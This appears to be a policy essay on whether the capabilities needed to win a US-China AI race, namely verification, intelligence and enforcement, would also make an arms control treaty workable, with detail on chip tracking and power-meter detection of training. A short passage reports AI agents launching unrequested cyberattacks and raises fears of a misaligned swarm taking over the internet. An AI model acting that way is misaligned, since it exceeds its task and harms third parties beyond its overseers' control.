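# Why the capabilities needed to win an AI race would also make cooperation feasible

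## Background: the AI race and how arms control agreements work

The shared-capabilities argument is the claim that the capabilities a state needs to win a race to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would also make an agreement to limit the race workable. Analysts who make this argument say that, to win, a state must be able to track its rival's progress, make the rival stop, and confirm that it has stopped. States that sign an arms control agreement need the same abilities. If the argument is right, a government cannot consistently claim both that it can win the race and that an agreement is hopeless because nobody could check or enforce it. Even if an agreement were workable, governments might still choose not to make one.

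### Who is racing, and for what

The race is mainly between the United States and China, and companies do most of the development. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the two countries as superpowers that are hurrying to build the most powerful AI systems first because each sees AI as critical to their rivalry.

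The end point of the AI race is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away and that AI would soon be better than people at essentially everything. Treaty drafters want a definition tied to the danger they hope to avert. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

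The American government now uses nearly the same phrase for something much broader. In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official use, according to the White House announcement *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. An American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may therefore mean a chatbot already on sale.

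A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to overcome any rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Overcoming the deterrent is the hard part, because it rests on weapons that would survive an attack and could be fired in reply. An attacker would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles before they fired, cripple the command system that controls them, or shoot down the missiles that were launched. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists more modest military uses of AI: better intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre, and back-office work. These could change how armed forces fight without undermining either side's nuclear deterrent.

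### The argument for racing

The US government declares on its official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that it intends to win the AI race. It argues that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, regards an American technological lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's latest five-year plan, Lonergan notes, calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

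Laboratory leaders who worry seriously about AI's risks also argue for staying ahead. After the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic called for more attention to keeping democracies in the lead. Amodei argues that powerful AI will bring great benefits, above all in medicine, and that many actors are able to build it. If a democracy abstains, the technology will still be built, and the democracy will either forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, which could use it for repression at home and pressure abroad. He concludes that democracies have to build it first, and with care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again argued that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

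The speed of recent progress makes the case more urgent. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it continues, a lead of a few months might widen rather than close as it once would have, and a country that paused for a few months might never catch up. When the companies began to talk of slowing down, David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected more simply that adversaries with no such qualms would catch up.

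Most of these statements are about leading in markets, standards, cyber defence or the technology itself. Such a lead is easier to achieve than a decisive military advantage, and a country can hold it for years while the race continues.

### The companies' slowdown commitments

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of rival American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay in the morning and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

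Besides the acceleration, Amodei cited one incident as a reason. A swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

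- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help, settle common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

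Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to giving the evaluators access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators on those terms. This was the most definite commitment made in September. The companies left open how much they would slow down, and Berkowitz wondered whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

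He also said that democracies could slow down by themselves only by as much as the American lead, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead if US companies slowed by more than that. The rule is sensible, but a government can apply it only if it knows how large the lead is, which requires knowing how far China has got.

At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. China's government controls its developers more tightly. Sheehan says it has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, though the early rules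 dealt mainly with online information. This difference matters for any treaty, because a state that promises a limit has to impose it on its own firms.

### The parts of an arms control agreement

Arms control is a bargain between states that expect to remain rivals. An agreement needs a limit, a way to check it, a judgement on compliance and a response to violation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, illustrates all four.

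**The limit.** The two governments agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A limit like this specifies a physical object and a number, which leaves less to argue about later. Proposals for AI differ widely in what they would limit. Amodei thinks the most feasible option would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. He expects a joint requirement to test models before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missile numbers, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing that states block the premature development of superintelligence.

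Negotiators could establish a missile's range through physics and testing, but nobody can be sure what an AI system will be able to do until somebody has built it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* addresses this uncertainty by requiring the parties to assume that any developer who breaches the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

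Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a limit. A state can collect some of this evidence itself through national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems, used without entering the other state's territory. For example, analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs. Cooperative verification relies on access or data that the inspected state agrees to provide, such as a list of its missile bases and the number of missiles at each. Its most intrusive form is on-site inspection. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and examined shipments that left it. It is much less clear how well any of these methods would work on AI development.

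An arms control agreement needs a way to decide whether a party has broken it. If an inspector finds one more missile than the treaty allows, the cause might be a violation, a clerical error or a disagreement over the treaty's wording. Some treaties leave this decision to an international body. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to discuss complaints, but each government reached its own conclusion. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, had tested a cruise missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and no court or other body had the authority to settle the dispute.

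A state that concludes its rival has cheated can protest, impose sanctions, build the banned weapon itself, leave the treaty or, in extreme cases, use force. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after concluding that Russia had violated it. The United States regained the right to build the banned missiles, but Russia kept the ones it had. The injured party wants enforcement capacity, which is the ability to stop a violation or leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, and withdrawal provides little of this.

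Negotiators worry most about breakout, in which a state rushes past an agreed limit and tries to succeed before others can respond. For instance, a state that has promised to enrich uranium only for power stations might expel the inspectors and produce enough for a bomb within weeks. To stop a breakout, other states must detect it, judge the evidence and respond before it succeeds.

### Where the two governments stand in December 2026

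The present talks began in May, when Trump visited Beijing and he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents involving national security.

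After the summit, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the two sides would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's account, which Lonergan quotes, uses only "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained publicly which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to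 preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen statement limits how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build systems as capable as they can. Bessent described no way to verify compliance, which would be difficult because satellite images can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

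Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control because they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Sheehan, writing in July, thought that binding, enforceable agreements were probably not possible for the time being, but he still saw a use for talks. Leaders who know nothing of the other side's safeguards will assume there are none, and a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side's participants have thought seriously about a risk, even if it cannot show what they will do.

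As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no verified limit on AI development. Trump and Xi are likely to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs appear to be the main issue left over from Shenzhen.

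## The argument premise by premise, and what winning means

### Where the argument comes from

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the shared-capabilities argument in his May 2025 essay "Contain and verify". At OpenAI he had worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. While there, he kept wondering what would happen after the United States safely built powerful AI before China did, since China could still build its own. He concluded that the United States might need two more things before the competition was really over.

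Winning can mean containment, which is keeping China's AI below a stated level of capability rather than reaching that level first. Adler's example is an AI system that can disrupt the command and control of nuclear weapons. If the American system worked nine times in ten and the Chinese system one time in twenty, the United States would be far ahead, but no American president would accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of the country's nuclear forces. China has the same reason to keep such a system out of American hands, so Adler calls the interest in containment mutual.

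Adler calls the other requirement verifiable yielding, which means the United States has to be confident that China has stopped trying to build powerful AI. Otherwise China might overtake the United States later, or lose control of a system in the rush to catch up. Adler warned that researchers had barely studied how to confirm that a country is not developing AGI. He added that the same methods could help the two countries slow the race or avoid it.

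A commenter objected that mutual containment would amount to everyone on Earth committing never to build superintelligence, which would be hard to achieve. Adler didn't dispute this, but replied that he wanted people who favour racing to see how much it would take to end the competition, and to notice that the factors needed to win would also support cooperation. He concluded that either cooperation is more possible than they might think, or winning is even harder.

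### The five premises

Adler put the point in a couple of sentences. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A state wins the race only if its rival stops.
2. To make a rival stop, and to know that it has stopped, a state needs verification, intelligence superiority and enforcement capacity.
3. An agreement to limit the race needs the same three capabilities, and is workable if the parties have them.
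4. The capabilities exist before the race is decided.
5. Both sides have enough of them.

If all five premises are true and one of the states can win, an agreement is feasible. The premises also imply that if the lack of one of the capabilities makes an agreement infeasible, it makes winning infeasible too.

The pessimistic conclusion is easier to defend because it needs only the first two premises. If nobody can tell whether China has stopped developing more powerful AI, the United States cannot rely on a treaty and cannot know that it has won. The optimistic conclusion needs all five premises, and it needs the three capabilities to be enough for an agreement. But even if both governments are very good at spying, they might fail to reach one, for example because they can't define a limit they would both accept.

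Winning an AI race and maintaining a treaty require somewhat different capabilities. Verification should be easier under a treaty, because the parties can let inspectors in, whereas a state trying to win has to watch a rival that is hiding things. Enforcement may be harder, because a treaty partner has to be able to punish an equal, while a winner coerces a weaker state. Only one side can have intelligence superiority, since it includes knowing more about the rival than the rival knows about you. For an agreement, it is enough that each side can learn more than the other would choose to reveal.

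Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties would not trust each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks arms control is the wrong model because Washington and Beijing both mistake AI for a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries compete over the computing power, chip factories and talent that go into it. AI's generality is a serious problem for any treaty that tries to cover all of it. But a state that hopes to win by making its rival stop has the same problem, because it too must distinguish a forbidden programme from an ordinary one. The objection therefore counts against that kind of victory as well as the treaty. The institute seems to have a different contest in mind, one between industrial bases,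 which a state could win without making its rival stop.

### Timing and balance

The premise about timing matters because superintelligence might supply the missing capabilities. For example, it might be able to find every hidden data centre in a rival's territory. But if only the winner has it, it comes too late to help anyone negotiate.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term strategic effects of AI, predicts that AI will first make it possible to write provably secure software, because it is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems. Trustworthy software would then make possible tools that let a state prove selected facts about its systems without revealing everything else. New systems would be deployed at scale only later, because that depends on factories. If he is right, the tools for checking an agreement will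 exist before any new arsenal does.

Drexler is more confident about the order of the steps than about the time between them, and he allows that fast progress could compress the whole sequence, which would leave little time to negotiate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that past agreements with serious verification took years to research, negotiate and carry out. If the tools appear only months before the race is decided, premise 4 would be true but of little use. Governments can do some of the work early. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to security.

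An agreement has to satisfy both states, so the balance of intelligence between them matters. If American agencies could see inside Chinese laboratories and China could see nothing of American ones, the United States might be able to win, but China would have no good reason to trust a treaty. Neither government can be sure which side has the advantage. Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A treaty can reduce the imbalance if the better-informed state is willing to offer access that its rival could never have obtained alone.

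### Feasibility and willingness

The five premises are about whether cooperation is feasible. Even if all of them are true, the two governments might refuse to sign an agreement because they expect to win or because they want the technology more than they fear it.

Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) shows why the distinction matters. He doubts that binding agreements are possible for now, and he expects governments to make the most important decisions at home, based on what each sees as its national and political self-interest. He therefore recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This is mostly a judgement about what the governments want, so it could be correct even if inspectors had every instrument they needed.

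The National Institute for Public Policy questions China's motives for signing an agreement, because China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which most AI products depend) and in the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. If China signed with that intention, American officials would have a greater need for verification to catch it cheating, but its bad faith would not show that verification was impossible.

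### Winning as being first

Premise 1, that a state wins only if its rival stops, depends on what winning means. The simplest meaning is being first. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan says that the United States must win this race as it won the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes this approach as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. An article in Lawfare objects that AI has no equivalent to the space race's flag on the Moon.

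Some people think that coming first would be enough. According to their reasoning, which the Institute for Law & AI sets out and rejects, the first country to build AI that is smarter than people will dominate the world, possibly forever, and the loser will at best live under its domination. If so, the winner need not worry much about what its rival does afterwards.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* how reaching AGI first would lead to that kind of dominance. He supposes that the United States gets there a year or two before China. China's leaders then know that AGI is possible, and every month they learn more about how to build it. They can copy the American system or steal it. They declare a national emergency and expect to have their own AGI in about a year. Gwern asks what the United States would do with that year.

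He considers several things the side that is ahead could do. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with China, or license it, to buy China off. Or it could do nothing and have a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese systems arrive.

Gwern wants advocates of racing to name the option they favour and explain why a real government would carry it out, given that governments usually prefer an easier stopgap. He doesn't accept "we'll ask the AI" as a plan, because the AI's advice won't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

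To make China stop by hacking or air strikes, the United States would have to find the Chinese programmes, do more damage than China could repair, and check that the damage was real. A licence is a bargain whose terms somebody has to monitor. If the United States does nothing, China catches up. A state can therefore be first without anyone stopping, so premise 1 is false in this sense of winning. But the victory may last only a year. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute quotes, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he doubts that the United States could keep its monopoly, just as it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

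### Winning as a lasting lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defines success differently. It describes a continuing contest with no finish line, on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during economic upheaval. The company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models if they act soon.

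The plan depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic wants the US government to close loopholes in the export controls on advanced chips and to disrupt distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models. It also expects the advantage to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

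To keep its lead, the United States needs China to go slower, and keep going slower, but not to stop. Even so, it would need weaker versions of the same three capabilities: estimating how far behind China is, detecting chips that reach China illegally, and punishing the people who send them. In May, Anthropic estimated the gap at "at least several months", with some uncertainty. An agency that gets good at tracking smuggled chips is also better prepared to check compliance with a treaty that limits large data centres. The shared-capabilities argument therefore still has some force, although a country could track chips well enough to keep its lead but not well enough to trust a treaty.

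A lead of a year or two could be worth having. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel more pressure to release models before taking proper precautions, and that talks with China on safety are more likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expects recursive self-improvement to set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the leader may have to pause for perhaps six months during it to make sure the systems are safe. A two-year lead would leave time for that pause, but a two-month lead would not.

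Adler's nuclear example shows that such a lead, by itself, only delays China. If China is 18 months behind, it gets the dangerous system 18 months later. That helps a government that wants time, but a government that needs China never to have the system benefits only if it uses the time to prevent that.

Economic leadership requires even less of the rival. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark from an innovation race and a platform race. An innovation race can have many winners. In a platform race, countries compete to have the world build on their technology, and the competition never ends. According to the paper, China increasingly concentrates on innovation and platforms. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* likewise notes that Xi speaks of taking the lead and winning advantages in AI, not of winning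 or losing a war, and that AGI is less central to the plans of leading Chinese developers.

A country that wants only this kind of economic leadership does not need its rivals to stop developing AI, so the shared-capabilities argument does not apply to it. But such a country also has less reason to resist a limit on superintelligence. As Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The two countries could in principle accept a limit on the most dangerous systems and compete over everything else.

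### Winning by disarming the rival

Aschenbrenner describes the most ambitious version of victory, which is also the strongest reply to Adler. He argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could let a country destroy its rival's military power, including its nuclear weapons, without taking significant casualties.

Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, but he estimates that its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as those decades did. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and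 sabotage its nuclear forces, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

A country with this much power could disarm its rival without first checking whether the rival had stopped, and deal with the data centres afterwards.

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks such an attack is very unlikely to be reliable. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may already be in the air, and hidden or buried stores of weapons, all at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. A real attacker would have backups for some steps,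 but it would also face an enemy trying to make them fail.

The defender can cheaply make the attacker's problem harder by deploying decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons on the seabed or even inside the attacker's country. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on the defender's communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the defender's government.

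A country that disarms its rival therefore still needs information. It has to locate every nuclear weapon that could reach its cities, whereas a treaty would require it to check whether a few large AI projects have stopped. Afterwards it has to make sure that nobody rebuilds. But Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence would supply this information to the winner alone. If so, the capabilities would come too late for a treaty and only one side would have them, so premises 4 and 5 would both be false. Adler's argument would then fail, because a country could win even though no agreement had ever been feasible.

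It is hard to say how likely this is. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's countermeasures are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work, but they cannot prove it would fail.

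But a government has to decide whether to race before it knows the answer, and it has to survive until its system is ready. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China will not start a preventive war in the meantime. He also seems to assume that the United States could then frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it, at an acceptable cost. They call this "a tall order". They think China might hold back because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear-armed country is extremely dangerous. Those reasons would weaken if the American lead became obvious. Drexler worries that the leader's growing confidence in victory could cause a catastrophe, because a state convinced it was losing might turn to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

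### Winning as containment

If winning means containment, premise 1 is true almost by definition. The United States has contained China's AI only if that AI stays below the specified level, so the United States has to keep checking that it does. Adler thinks the United States might need a truly dominant lead to get China to accept this, and that such a lead is far from assured.

Containment could still allow powerful AI to be built. In another reply, Adler suggested that both countries might agree to develop it only through an international collaboration. They would still need to check that neither had a separate project at home.

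Aschenbrenner also calls for containment after the race. He wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world, offering help with peaceful uses of AI to countries that comply and threatening the others with its military power. He considers a treaty between near-equals "fanciful". He argues that breaking out of it would be too easy and that a country that fell even months behind might never catch up, so each side would be strongly tempted to cheat and would strongly fear that the other was cheating.

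Yet the regime he prefers would also have to detect breakouts, and in more countries, since he worries about North Korea and Iran as well as China. He could answer that a dominant power can act more slowly. If a cheat starts several years behind, the United States has time to find its project and shut it down, whereas between equals a delay of a few weeks might be too long. This distinction is fair, and it means that a treaty between equals needs faster detection and response than a regime run by one dominant state. How much faster depends on how long a breakout would take, which nobody knows.

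### How Katzke and Futerman's argument differs

Like Adler, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing supports cooperation. Adler starts from the capabilities a winner would need, while Katzke and Futerman start from what an advocate of racing has to believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

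Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and consider what follows. If China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would end their security, they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. If a system can defeat the armed forces of a great power, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Loss of control also becomes more likely, because the system could gain such an advantage only by improving very quickly, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Even if the system stays under control, the few people who command it would hold enormous power over their own country, perhaps enough to end its democracy. They conclude that both states would be better off not racing, provided each can trust the other to hold back.

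Either argument could fail without the other. If engineers learned to control superintelligence reliably, one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would largely disappear, but the United States would still need to know whether China had stopped. If inspectors could not detect a secret project, Adler's pessimistic conclusion would apply, and racing would be just as dangerous.

The two arguments do share a point about secrecy. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project, because China could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff. They note that verification looks promising for the same reasons.

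They also cover the case in which Adler's argument is weakest. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm a rival at once, a state might win without first having any of the capabilities that an agreement needs. But Katzke and Futerman start from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner this power, and the more firmly China's leaders hold that belief, the more reason they have to attack before the American system is finished.

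## Verification: knowing that a rival has stopped

Whether a state has won the race or signed a treaty, it has to find out if its rival is secretly developing AI beyond some level. A winner needs to confirm that a defeated or outpaced rival has given up, just as the parties to a treaty need to confirm that each is staying under a limit.

### What each state has to confirm

Unless a winner is strong enough to force inspectors on its rival, it has to rely on national technical means and spies. It also has to keep watching indefinitely, because the rival's engineers still know enough to start again. Treaty partners can agree in advance on what inspectors may see, though the inspections last only as long as the treaty. Each partner also has to open its own sites, so Chinese inspectors would visit American laboratories too.

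A treaty would probably leave a lot of AI work legal. Inspectors who find 50,000 chips running at full power would have to work out what the chips are computing, because training a larger model might break the treaty's limit, while running a finished model for users (inference) would not. The winner of an AI race would face the same problem unless it made its rival switch everything off, which few countries would accept.

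*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The winner of an AI race and a party to a treaty both have to search for undeclared sites.

Most proposals focus on computing power because developers cannot build advanced AI without it, as a United Nations (2025) brief argues. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms or data.

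### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. They would then count the chips there and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments gave access. China would also have to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

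Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This gives a rough but high upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

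An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the stock to specific buildings, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should be able to locate more.

Chips could also report their location by sending signed replies to servers around the world. The delay in each reply would set an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. But anyone who extracted the secret key used to sign the replies could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs better chip security than exists now.

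### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre can be detected mainly by its cooling equipment. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, needs about a kilowatt, including its supporting equipment. A site with 10,000 of them therefore uses about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where large cooling towers would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, though the test included only four of these smaller sites.

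The table compares how visible a cluster is with how quickly it could perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for any training run. The times assume that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| H100 chips | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
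| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any cluster larger than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The last row suggests why the threshold is so low. Even a site with 1,000 chips, which could reach the training compute limit in a month, could look like an ordinary commercial building, so satellites cannot help inspectors enforce the threshold.

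Electricity records may help investigators identify data centres, which draw a steady load, whereas most commercial buildings use less power at night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and investigators need the utility's cooperation to see the records. A treaty could require utilities to cooperate, but a winner without access would have to steal the records.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail, though they add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in public research.

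A small hidden site may matter less to a winner than to a treaty partner. A winner that keeps improving its own systems can stay ahead of a rival with 10,000 secret chips for some time. But if a treaty has frozen everyone else at 10^24 operations, the same cluster could reach thirty times that limit in three months. So a treaty partner has less room for error, even though it gets better access.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

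**Power meters.** When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

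They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective was varying how much work the chips did between exchanges, which hid the rhythm in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still caught 87% of these runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small real training experiment, the disguise also meant that the model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

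These are good results for a meter that an inspector could clamp onto a cable, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre with many chips. The method also detects a rhythm, not training itself, so some legitimate work could cause a false alarm.

A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the chip's settings and even on the numbers it is multiplying. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because a cheat can use a faster format. It fell to about 6% when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

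**Tamper-evident logs.** Re-running the work requires a reliable record of what it was. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one way to get it:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes along a data centre's cables.
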